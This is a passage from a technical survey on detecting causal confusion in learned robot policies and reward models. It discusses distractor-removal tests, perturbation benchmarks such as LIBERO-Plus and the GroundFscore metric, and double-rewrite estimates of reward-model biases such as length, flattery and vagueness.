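A policy can have a good loss but perform badly even when no distractor is present. In two of Park and Levine's tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely, even with unlimited fresh demonstrations, while policies that committed to 25 steps at a time did well. A gap between loss and performance is therefore weak evidence of causal confusion by itself, and the auditor also needs to see the gap shrink when the suspected input is removed.

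### The same test on learned rewards

Tien and colleagues asked the same question about rewards instead of policies in a study first released in 2022 and revised in 2023. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward so that they could tell a bad reward model from a good one. In the three main tasks, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, a robot feeds a person, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. They generated 324 recordings of varying quality by making an expert policy act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, and labelled all 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and a policy on the reward model. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for a policy trained on the true reward.

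| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate | Return under the true reward | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.100 / 0.827 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 / 0.990 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 / 0.970 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column shows whether a low success rate arises because the reward model is wrong, or because it is right and the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to find a policy that does well under it. If the algorithm were at fault, the good policy would score higher under the learned reward than the bad one. In all three tasks it scores lower, so the reward model is wrong, and optimising it better would not have favoured the good policy.

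The check gave the opposite result on a fourth task, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. A reward model trained on all 52,326 pairs scored the policy trained on it at 191 and the good policy at 816. The first policy ran badly, with a true return of 1,237 against 3,447, but the optimiser was to blame, since the learned reward scored the better policy higher. With only 780 pairs, the learned reward scored its own policy higher, by 1,608 to 1,101. The check needs a good policy for comparison. Tien and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward, but a competent human demonstration scored by the reward model could serve the same purpose.

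More data did not reliably help. On the reaching task, increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% but lowered the true return from −13 to −43. On the feeding task, the same increase raised success from 0.057 to 0.603.

### Removing the distractors

The reaching arm had learned to fold up and spin. Its true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort spent, which account for 5 of the reward model's 13 inputs. The other 8, including the joint angles and rotation speeds, are distractors. Removing all 8 improved performance drastically. When only some were removed, performance worsened almost in proportion to the number left in.

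The speeds caused so much harm because optimisation could push them far outside the range in the training data. High speed was very weakly correlated with high reward in that data, and the model gave speed a slight positive weight. Suppose the weight is 0.05 and recorded speeds stay below 5. Speed then adds at most 0.25 to the reward at each step, too little to change many comparisons. But a policy that learns to spin at a speed of 100 gains 5 per step. Test accuracy reflects an input's effect only over the recorded range, so it can miss a much larger effect over the range the policy can reach.

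A distractor test can only detect reliance on inputs that the network could do without. Removing distractors did not help with the feeding robot because its reward model misused a relevant input, the signed difference between spoon and mouth. With every irrelevant input gone, the model still uses this difference with the wrong sign on the far side of the mouth. The auditor cannot remove the difference as well, because a reward model needs information about where the spoon is relative to the mouth to reward feeding.

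The itch-scratching task shows another limit of the removal test. A successful scratch requires touching the right spot, moving the contact point by a minimum distance and not pressing too hard. The reward model didn't learn this combination even with the distractors removed, more data, a larger network and perfect labels. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had happened. So if an auditor removes every suspected distractor and still doesn't get a good policy, that result doesn't show that the remaining inputs are harmless, or that any of the removed ones caused the failure.

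### Noisy labels and missing inputs

Because people make mistakes when they compare recordings, Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller. One chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to the early part of a recording, one skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. The random labeller mislabelled under 3% of pairs, and reward models trained on its labels had test accuracy at least as high as those trained on perfect labels. In one comparison, models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. Label noise and distractors together did more damage than either alone.

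Leaving out a *relevant* input can be as harmful as including a distractor. In one version of the feeding task, the reward model received no information about the food itself. Success was 0.040, compared with 0.973 when the reward model had all the relevant inputs, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. (The 0.973 is far above the 0.603 in the table, probably because the network was larger, since feeding was the one task where larger reward models steadily helped.) A policy trained on the true reward without the same information succeeded 99% of the time, so only the reward model needed it. Without it, the reward model put more weight on a joint angle and two components of the action, none of which affects the true reward. An auditor who removes a relevant input by mistake may therefore cause the dependence on irrelevant features that the test is meant to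 detect.

Collecting fresh labels did not solve the problem either. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten recordings of the current policy, labelled them against each other and the old ones, and continued training. Test error stayed low, but the policy still performed poorly. This is less encouraging than Christiano and colleagues' experience with Pong, although Tien and colleagues call their experiment preliminary.

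### Fixed datasets and swapped colours

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, study reward confusion, their term for causal confusion in a reward model, when all the recordings exist before anyone labels them. In three of their six small grid-world tasks, the distractor is a glass of water that the agent carries. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. A successful agent walks to the goal and stays there, so calm water predicts success, but the water also calms if the agent stops anywhere else. They also keep low-scoring recordings to at most a tenth of the data, because failures are expensive to collect in practice. This limit removes many of the recordings in which the agent stands still in the wrong place.

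With standard training, 6 of 25 runs failed. The remedy is to choose the recordings the reward model is most uncertain about and sort them into a single ranking, so that each answer implies many other comparisons. This cut the failures to 2 of 25, though the difference could still be chance ($p = 0.08$). Standard training needed ten times as much data to become equally consistent.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested reward models by swapping a distractor, the colours of two cubes, after training. The robot had to handle the larger cube, which always had the same colour in the training data for each task. In the task of pulling the larger cube, the accuracy of a reward model trained on images fell from 100% to 5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was almost always choosing by colour. When the model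 received a list of positions, sizes and colours instead of images, accuracy on the same task fell only to 87%. Colour and size were perfectly correlated in the training data in both cases, so how much a distractor harms accuracy depends on the form of the input, and a test on one version of a system may not apply to another.

Their remedy is to have people state a reason for each preference, such as "the cube is larger", and to train the model so that the part of its internal representation matching that reason explains the choice. With four tasks trained together on images, accuracy after the swap was at least 96%. The reasons were synthetic and always named the right feature, which real annotators may not always do.

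More data cannot fix some cases. Guo and colleagues describe a network that learns to correct a robot's existing policy. The network receives the policy's action $a_b$ and must predict $a_h - a_b$, where $a_h$ is the human operator's action. Because the label includes $-a_b$, copying the input with a minus sign is part of the exact solution, however many corrections people supply.

### Finding suspects from the starting state

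All of these tests begin with an input that someone already suspects. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose a way to find suspect inputs without querying the expert or using a reward function. The method relies on control over how each demonstration starts, which the people recording demonstrations usually have.

Once an episode is under way, nearly everything correlates with everything else, because all of it shares a past. At the first moment there is no past, and if the experimenter sets the starting state at random, nothing else can have influenced it. Their procedure checks each observed feature as follows:

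1. Across many demonstrations, test whether any variable of the starting state, such as the distance to an obstacle, is statistically related to the feature in the first frame.
2. Test whether the same variable is related to the expert's actions in the next few steps.
3. If no variable passes both tests, mask the feature before training.

The procedure leaves the road visible because the distance to an obstacle affects both the picture of the road and the driver's braking. It masks the brake light because the starting position doesn't affect whether the light is on in the first frame.

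Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, this never masks a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert follows the same rule throughout, reacts within a known number of steps, and attends only to features that reflect the underlying state. It does not guarantee that every feature the expert ignores will be masked. The obstacle's shadow, for example, would pass both tests and remain unmasked even if the driver never looks at it. The bowl beside the coffee cup would be masked if the experimenter placed bowl and cup independently, but not if they always moved together.

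The method was tested on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a two-jointed arm, with the previous action drawn in the corner of the image as a distractor. On the pole task, the masked policy performed nearly as well as one trained with that corner covered by hand. On the arm task it still did worse, probably because the encoder had mixed the distractor with relevant features. The method shows which inputs the *demonstrator* ignores, so it can identify inputs to test before a policy is trained, but it cannot show whether a given policy uses them.

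*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) intervenes on the agent's actions instead. Its benchmark adds up to 100 distractors to reinforcement learning tasks, some of which rise over an episode as reward typically does. Changing the actions has no effect on the distractors, which distinguishes them from the parts of the state that the agent controls. This test would miss the brake light, because the driver's actions control it.

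### From the training procedure to the finished model

Distractor tests have a good record on the faults they are suited to. They exposed the previous-action fault in all five of de Haan and colleagues' tasks and the spinning-arm fault in Tien and colleagues' experiments, but they missed the feeding robot's fault. How often they raise false alarms is less clear, because these experiments mostly tested inputs that the researchers expected to do harm. Extra inputs can cause false alarms by making learning harder, even if they correlate with nothing. De Haan and colleagues controlled for this in MountainCar and Hopper by replacing the input with noise instead of deleting it. The tests can also miss a fault when another input carries the same information as the one removed. For example, a network trained without the dashboard can learn to use the dashboard light's reflection in the windscreen,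 and it will then drive as badly as a network trained with the dashboard.

A more basic limitation is that the model awaiting deployment may be neither of the two networks the test compares. The comparison shows only that an input *can* mislead a training procedure, and the result depends on both the procedure and chance. De Haan and colleagues found that the previous action did not noticeably harm policies trained by generative adversarial imitation learning, which lets the policy act during training and rewards it for behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's. If 24% of training runs go wrong, as in the grid worlds, five retrained networks will all look fine a quarter of the time ($0.76^5 \approx 0.25$), and an auditor needs eleven runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even then, the auditor learns roughly how often the procedure fails, but not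 whether the finished model is one of the failures.

Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the proprioceptive input but shifting the reported height of the hand to cancel out the change in table height. With that correction, a policy that used the state succeeded in all 30 trials at each of the two new heights, whereas every trial had failed without it. The test required 60 trials on the robot and no second network.

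## Editing one thing at a time: perturbation tests for robot policies

Zhao and colleagues changed only one input of a finished policy when they corrected the reported height of the robot's hand. An auditor can do the same with other inputs, and needs two kinds of edit. A null edit should leave the policy's output unchanged, while a causal edit should change it in a known way.

The book-pulling robot in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, which was misled by the background colour, illustrates both kinds of edit. Against a white background it succeeded in only 44% of trials, often pulling a book out horizontally when another lay on top and making the upper one fall. Changing the background colour is a null edit because the right motion stays the same, while adding or removing the upper book is a causal edit because the robot should switch motions. A policy that follows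 the background fails both tests, since it changes its motion after the first edit and keeps it after the second.

Either kind of edit can mislead on its own. A policy that ignores its camera passes every null edit to the image, and one that reacts to any change responds to every causal edit, even though it also responds to irrelevant changes such as a passing shadow.

### Seven perturbations of one benchmark

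Most of the policies in this section are vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Many of them succeed at over 90% of the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) changed seven things about these tasks, one at a time, and tested ten policies. The table gives success rates in percent for three of them. The last row gives the figures that *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2026) quotes for a newer policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, under the same perturbations.

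| Policy | Original | Camera position | Robot's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 86.5 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 86.0 |

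In 2025, modest changes to the camera or the starting pose could cut a policy's success rate from about 95% to below 30%. Newer policies hold up much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average success rate of 87.8% across the perturbations, 2.1 points above $\pi_{0.5}$, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80% for a policy with no training beyond the standard tasks.

Among the seven columns, new lighting, backgrounds and wording are null edits, but a new starting pose is not, because the arm has to move differently to reach the same object. The layout column mixes both kinds of edit, so Fei and colleagues split it. Adding irrelevant objects barely affected five of the ten policies, but moving the target object caused performance to fall sharply. They conclude that the policies had partly memorised where objects stand, which adding clutter alone would not have revealed.

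They also checked whether policies that tolerated new lighting were ignoring their cameras. With every camera blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. With only the external camera blacked out, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. The wrist camera films objects close up, where a change in room lighting matters less, so the robustness to lighting was probably genuine.

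### Policies that ignore the instruction

The policies' robustness to rewording was less genuine than it looked. Rewording the instructions lowered the ten policies' scores by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop among the seven perturbations, but a policy that ignores instructions will pass any test that only rewords them. Fei and colleagues therefore deleted the instructions, which barely changed OpenVLA-OFT's performance on one group of tasks, called Object. They then changed the target named in the instruction, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, while keeping the scene the same. Success at the new task dropped nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the old one.

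Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded at 69.1% of LIBERO tasks with no instruction at all, $\pi_{0.5}$ at 51.7% and $\pi_0$ at 18.5%. The exception was a group of tasks called Goal, where none of the three did better than about 10%. (Fei and colleagues describe a significant fall only on the long tasks, where Fang and colleagues measured 85% for OpenVLA-OFT.)

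In Goal, one scene supports ten tasks, so the robot can tell which one to do only from the instruction. In Object, each task has its own set of surrounding objects, so the robot can identify the task from the image alone. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, kept the starting scene fixed, gave the instruction for another task that was possible in it, and checked which task the robot completed. OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly instructed task in 97% of episodes on Goal and in at most 1% on Object. The gap was just as large for a single policy trained on all the tasks, so an auditor who tested that policy only on Goal would have concluded that it follows instructions.

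The result also depends on how developers trained the policy. On the same Object scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction in four ways on a benchmark of 28 simulated tasks, running 200 episodes for each task and perturbation. They paraphrased the instruction, removed it, replaced it with another task's instruction, or replaced it with random English words. None of these changes had much effect on ACT, the policy that predicts short sequences of actions, and the researchers suspect that ACT ignores the instruction. The two-armed version of $\pi_{0.5}$ lost 63.6% of its original success rate with a paraphrase, 72.2% with no instruction, 87.8% with another task's instruction and 91.2% with random words.

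These drops in success show that $\pi_{0.5}$ is sensitive to the words in its instructions, but not that it follows them. A paraphrase describes the same task, so it should not have changed success. Another task's instruction should lower success at the original task if the policy follows instructions, but random words lowered success just as much. $\pi_{0.5}$ also had little room to fall, since its success averaged 12.6% before any perturbation, compared with 44.5% for ACT. ACT would rank first for robustness to paraphrase, apparently because its actions don't depend on the text.

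One likely reason that policies neglect instructions is that their training data vary far more in what the robot sees than in what people tell it. As *APT* (2026) points out, this is because every image and action in a demonstration shares a single instruction. If the images already identify the task, a policy can fit the data without using the instruction.

But a perfect correlate in the data does not always become a shortcut. Xie and Alanwar painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image for the Goal tasks, using a different colour for each task, and fine-tuned a policy on these images. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. Removing the square or changing its colour shifted no result by more than 5 points. Xie and Alanwar argue that the base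 model could already use instructions, and that these fitted the data well enough without the square. An auditor who inspected only the training data might have wrongly blamed the square, and the edits would have corrected that mistake.

A policy can also go to the object named in an instruction but perform the wrong movement. Tsagkas and colleagues trained policies on pairs of tasks, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana backwards, then asked them to rotate the banana. They gave one point for touching the right object, one for the right movement and one for finishing the task. $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 95.8% on the trained combinations and 38.2% on the swapped ones, where it went to the right object but usually performed the movement it had learned with that object. Liu and colleagues found the same tendency when they changed only the verb, for instance from pressing a stapler to moving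 it. In 100 simulated trials, their fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ performed the familiar operation 52 times and the instructed one 36 times. An audit that only swapped the named objects could miss this.

### Scoring both kinds of edit together

Liu and colleagues' score for whether actions follow the task evidence, GroundFscore, combines null and causal edits. They calculate it separately for edits to the image, the instruction and the robot's record of its own motion:

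1. Take a recorded observation $o$. Let $\pi(o)$ be the policy's action and $a^*$ the expert's. An action here is a list of numbers that describes about one second of movement.
2. Apply null edits, such as an extra object away from the arm's path or a paraphrase. The *spurious response* $R$ is the average size of the change in the policy's action, relative to the size of the expert's action.
3. Apply causal edits, such as naming a different object. The required change $\Delta a^*$ is the difference between two expert recordings that start from the same state, one under each condition. The *causal sensitivity* $S$ is the average fraction of this change that the policy makes.
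4. Limit $R$ and $S$ to the range from 0 to 1 and combine them.

Writing $e(o)$ for the edited observation, the formulas are

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \pi(e(o)) - \pi(o)\rVert}{\lVert a^*\rVert}\right], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\langle \pi(e(o)) - \pi(o),\ \Delta a^*\rangle}{\lVert \Delta a^*\rVert^2}\right],$$

$$\text{GroundFscore} = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}.$$

The average for $R$ is over null edits, and the average for $S$ is over causal edits. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results, so only movement in the required direction counts.

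For example, suppose an action is two distances in centimetres, the first to the right and the second forwards. The expert moves (10, 0) when asked for the apple and (0, 10) when asked for the pear, so the required change is (−10, 10) and its squared length is 200.

| Policy | Change after a paraphrase | $R$ | Change when asked for the pear | $S$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | none | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
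| Uses the instruction | 2 cm | 0.2 | (−8, 6) | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Twitches at any change | 10 cm | 1 | (−10, 10) | 1 | 0 |

For the second policy, $S = (80 + 60)/200 = 0.7$ and the score is $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 / (0.7 + 0.8) \approx 0.75$. The score is the harmonic mean of $S$ and $1-R$, which is high only if both are high. With a plain average, the policy that ignores the instruction and the one that twitches would both score 0.5.

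However, a high $S$ does not guarantee an accurate action. If asking for the pear instead of the apple changed the policy's action by (20, 40), $S$ would be $(-200 + 400)/200 = 1$. A policy that correctly moved (10, 0) for the apple would then move (30, 40) when asked for the pear, ending far from it.

### Does the score predict failures?

Liu and colleagues tested the score on a real two-armed robot, which had to put a named object into a named container, with six objects and three containers on the table. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 42% of 50 cases. In separate trials, they tested for particular shortcuts. When a distractor lay near the wrist camera, the robot moved toward it 68% of the time. When the gripper closed on nothing, the robot lifted the empty gripper 82% of the time.

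They trained policies in twelve ways, with three random seeds each, and compared the resulting 36 checkpoints. GroundFscore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding failures in the targeted trials, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. If the quantities are roughly normally distributed, choosing the policy with the higher GroundFscore would pick the less failure-prone of two policies about 76% of the time. Choosing by task success would do so about 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The 95% interval for the difference between the correlations runs from 0.12 to 0.68, so GroundFscore's advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

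Both kinds of edit contributed. Stability under null edits ($1-R$) had a correlation of only 0.44 by itself, and response to causal edits ($S$) only 0.38. Removing the wrist camera shows why stability is not enough. It cut distraction from 68% to 12%, but it also cut success from 42% to 26% and selection of the instructed object from 88% to 48% of trials. Stability alone ranks this policy above the one with the camera, whereas GroundFscore ranks it below.

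The score also helps to interpret the experiment with eight times as many demonstrations. The extra demonstrations raised success by 18 points but hardly changed the score or the rates of the targeted failures. Distraction fell from 74% to 66%, and lifting an empty hand fell from 86% to 80%. Liu and colleagues then added distractors to the wrist images, wrote more detailed instructions, and included recordings of random and failed movements. With these changes, the same eightfold increase in demonstrations raised success from 48% to 96% and the score from 0.36 to 0.66.

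This is good evidence that the score measures something task success misses, but it comes from one robot, one kind of task and one base model. The 36 checkpoints share twelve training recipes, several of which were designed to fix the failures that the trials test. The correlation may be lower for a shortcut that nobody anticipated. The study also sets no threshold below which a policy fails the audit, so it does not give a rate of misses or false alarms.

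### Policies trained on human video

In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained policies on head-mounted camera video of people working with their hands, using 30 minutes of video per task and no robot data. The policies succeeded in 92.5% of trials on a real robot. Every trial began with the object in a random position, which works as a causal edit because the gripper must go where the object now is. Five earlier methods trained on the same video averaged between 1.9% and 45% success. The weakest of them typically failed at the grasp, with the gripper arriving to one side of the object.

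Wang and colleagues' policies also worked with new backgrounds, lighting, cameras and objects without retraining. Separate vision models locate the objects and give the policies their positions relative to the hands, while other software paints the human arm out of the image. This design probably helps because the policies can rely less on the scenery.

*Ego Guidance* (2026), which adds human video to the training of a robot policy, reports less consistent results. Its policy succeeded in 9 of 10 trials at moving a cucumber, and in 9 under coloured flickering light, 8 with a checkered tablecloth and 5 with a carrot beside the cucumber. On a second task, handing over a flower, its successes fell from 8 of 10 to 2, 2 and 0 under the same kinds of change. Ten trials are too few to interpret small differences, but these drops are large. $\pi_{0.5}$ did worse than this policy on the perturbed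 cucumber task but better on the flower task, except with the tablecloth, where both succeeded twice. So robustness on one task is a poor guide to robustness on another, even for the same method.

Apart from the random object positions, these tests are mostly null edits. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) recommends also checking whether different instructions in the same scene change the robot's behaviour appropriately.

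### Choosing and making the edits

People choose the edits, so a test covers only the dependences that someone thought to look for. The seven standard perturbations in *LIBERO-Plus* include rewording the instruction but not changing its goal, and *LIBERO-Plus* needed two extra experiments to find that policies were ignoring their instructions. Building whole environments in which two goals call for different behaviour can expose more dependences, but someone still has to think of the two goals.

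Deciding whether an edit is null also takes judgement. In *Ego Guidance*, the distractors for the flower task were more flowers. If the instruction did not specify which flower to hand over, reaching for a different one was arguably not a mistake. Liu and colleagues rejected edits that would change the correct grasp, and their experiments suggest that this filtering matters. Training with distractors raised success from 42% to 52% when they were kept off the arm's path, but lowered it to 40% when they were placed anywhere, because some blocked the recorded movement.

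Edited inputs can also be unnatural. Liu and colleagues edited the images with an image-generation model, which may leave traces that a policy reacts to, so they used physical objects as distractors in the robot trials. Text has the same problem. When Xie and Alanwar kept only the content words of the instructions for the Goal tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the instructed task fell from 97% to 74%, although the remaining words still identified the task. When given an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performed one default task, such as turning on the stove. An auditor who tested only that task would think the robot had inferred the task from the scene.

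Simulation also distorts the results, which Morgan and colleagues measured by repeating five tasks on a real robot with ACT. Success relative to the unperturbed task differed between simulation and the real robot by 12.3 percentage points on average. Simulation can therefore reveal a large drop in success, but it is too imprecise to rank similar policies.

GroundFscore doesn't require running the robot, but it uses a single forward pass, which may not predict how a whole episode turns out. The robot might correct a bad first second of movement, or a small error might grow until the gripper misses. *LA4VLA* (2026) reduces this problem by testing only short movements with an obvious correct direction, such as lowering an object. It keeps the instruction fixed, removes the image or replaces it with one that conflicts with the instruction, and measures whether the predicted direction changes.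 The results are clear for short movements, but the method does not test longer tasks.

### Lost skill or wrong goal?

A robot's success rate can fall because the policy has a spurious objective or because the robot can no longer carry out the task. Xie and Alanwar found that degrading the camera images cut OpenVLA-OFT's completion of the instructed task from 97% to 11% on Goal, where it does follow instructions. The robot needs to see in order to grasp, so this fall doesn't show what its objective is. To distinguish the two explanations, an auditor has to record what the robot did instead.

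Fang and colleagues gave policies new instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's original task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Policies that had only lost their skill would not have completed the original task so often.

They then removed the object that the original task required. Across three policies, success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%, and the gripper touched the right object in 64% of trials, up from 39%. So the familiar object's presence caused at least some of the failures. But 40% is far below the success rates of over 94% on the original tasks, so missing skill or unfamiliar wording probably explains many of the remaining failures.

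A second experiment supports this mixed explanation. Let $a_0$ be the action that $\pi_{0.5}$ predicts without an instruction and $a_1$ the action it predicts with one. Fang and colleagues had the robot perform

$$a = a_0 + 1.5\,(a_1 - a_0),$$

which amplifies the effect of the instruction by half without any retraining. The policy then touched the right object in 40.5% of trials instead of 30.8%, and success rose from 13.2% to 16.8%. Amplification cannot create a skill that the policy lacks, so the policy must already have been able to do some of the tasks it had failed.

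Tests are easier to interpret when every target requires much the same skill. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues used three identical white cups, with 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. They moved the cups between trials. $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the left cup in only 20% of the trials in which the instruction named it, and the right cup in only 30%.

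## Perturbation tests for reward models

An auditor who edits a policy's input can compare the resulting action with the expert's, but editing a reward model's input yields only a new score. If a longer answer scores 0.4 higher than a shorter one, the auditor still has to find out whether length caused the difference and whether the longer answer deserved the higher score.

Researchers have studied both questions in the reward models used to train chatbots. These models take a prompt and a written response and output one number. Because the input is text, an auditor can have a language model make the edits.

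### The average effect of an attribute

A difference between a reward model's average scores for long and short responses does not establish length bias, because long responses also differ from short ones in other ways, such as how much correct information they contain. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give a similar example about sentiment in *RATE*. If the negative texts in a dataset also have more typos, a reward model that penalises only typos will appear to penalise negativity.

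The auditor wants the average effect of changing one attribute and nothing else. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Y(1)$ a response with the attribute, and $Y(0)$ the same response without it. Then

$$\text{average effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

With $W=1$ for responses that have the attribute and $W=0$ for those that lack it, the comparison of natural texts estimates a different quantity,

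$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y) \mid W=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y) \mid W=0\big],$$

which includes the effect of everything that accompanies the attribute.

A correlation and a perturbation test can disagree about the direction of a bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a leading reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B. On RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, its scores rose with response length (a rank correlation of 0.27). But padding correct answers to maths problems made the model score them above wrong answers less often. An auditor with only the correlation would have reported the wrong bias, although the two sets of texts differ, so this is not a strict reversal.

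An average effect can also hide a difference between adding an attribute and removing it. For example, lengthening terse responses may raise their scores a lot, while shortening long ones may lower their scores only slightly. Reber and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect separately for responses that already have the attribute and for those that lack it.

### Rewriting twice

Natural data almost never contain both $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$, so auditors ask a language model to rewrite one into the other. The rewriter usually changes other things too. Suppose a hypothetical reward model adds 0.5 for length and 0.8 for polished wording, and the auditor starts with a short, clumsy response.

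| Version | Length | Wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | short | clumsy | 2.0 |
| Rewritten to be longer | long | polished | 3.3 |
| Rewritten again to be shorter | short | polished | 2.8 |

The first rewrite raises the score by 1.3, but only 0.5 of this comes from length. RATE instead compares the two rewrites with each other, which gives 3.3 − 2.8 = 0.5. Both are polished, so the effect of the polish cancels. If $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is the response $y$ rewritten so that the attribute has the value $w$, the estimate from one short response is

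$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

For a long response, the rewriter shortens first and then lengthens. Averaging over all the responses gives the average effect.

Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If shortening also removed a useful example that added 0.4 to the score, the last row would score 2.4 and the estimate would be 0.9, nearly twice the true effect. Second, the unwanted changes and the attribute must contribute separately to the score. If length raised the score only in polished text, the RATE estimate would still be 0.5, although lengthening the original clumsy response would have no effect.

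The RATE paper tests its method on film reviews, adding typos only to those that begin with a vowel. It then estimates the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be close to zero. GPT-4o, the rewriter, corrects typos without being asked. One review with typos scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of −2.0 points, whereas RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite and natural-text estimates became more negative as the number of typos grew, while RATE's stayed near zero. This is good evidence that double rewriting removes this kind of error, but GPT-4o fixes typos whether it is rewriting to a vowel or to a consonant, so the test satisfies the first assumption almost by design.

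The correction also matters for ordinary reward models. On several of them, comparing natural texts gave much larger estimated effects for length and complexity than RATE did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The method is fairly cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. But it needs an attribute that a rewriter can change while leaving everything else nearly intact, and there is no objective measure of whether the rewriter has done so.

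Another concern is that edited text may no longer resemble real text. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about edits used to test language models' explanations, and instead use pairs of real records that differ in at most two features. That works for tables of patient data, but two natural essays rarely differ in only two ways.

### When the attribute deserves credit

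A reward model can be right to respond to length or format, since a numbered list is often the best format for a recipe and a longer explanation may be clearer. Even a perfect estimate of the effect therefore does not show that the model is at fault. To decide whether a higher score is a mistake, the auditor needs people's judgement of the same pair of responses.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) collected such judgements. It used RATE to make pairs of responses in which one version was longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. For each attribute, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The paper reports *skew*, which is how often the reward model scores the edited version higher, and *miscalibration*, which is how often the version it scores higher differs from the majority's choice.

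The results for structure show why both skew and miscalibration are needed. The reward models' skew towards lists was the strongest reported, at 89.5%, but people liked lists too, so miscalibration (the share of pairs on which the models disagreed with people) was only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, miscalibration exceeded 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

A reward model that favours flattering responses as often as people do may also still disagree with them on individual pairs. If both choose the flattering response half the time, they could disagree on every pair. The reward models favoured flattering responses slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs.

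Some of this disagreement is noise in the human labels. Suppose 60% of people would prefer one version of each pair. A panel of three chooses that version by majority vote with probability $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.65$, so a reward model that always agreed with most people would still show 35% miscalibration. Noise could therefore explain much of the 39.4% overall average, but the results for jargon and vagueness are too high to be explained this way.

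Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the response with the attribute was always the worse one. Miscalibration fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure, because the training had penalised a preference that people shared.

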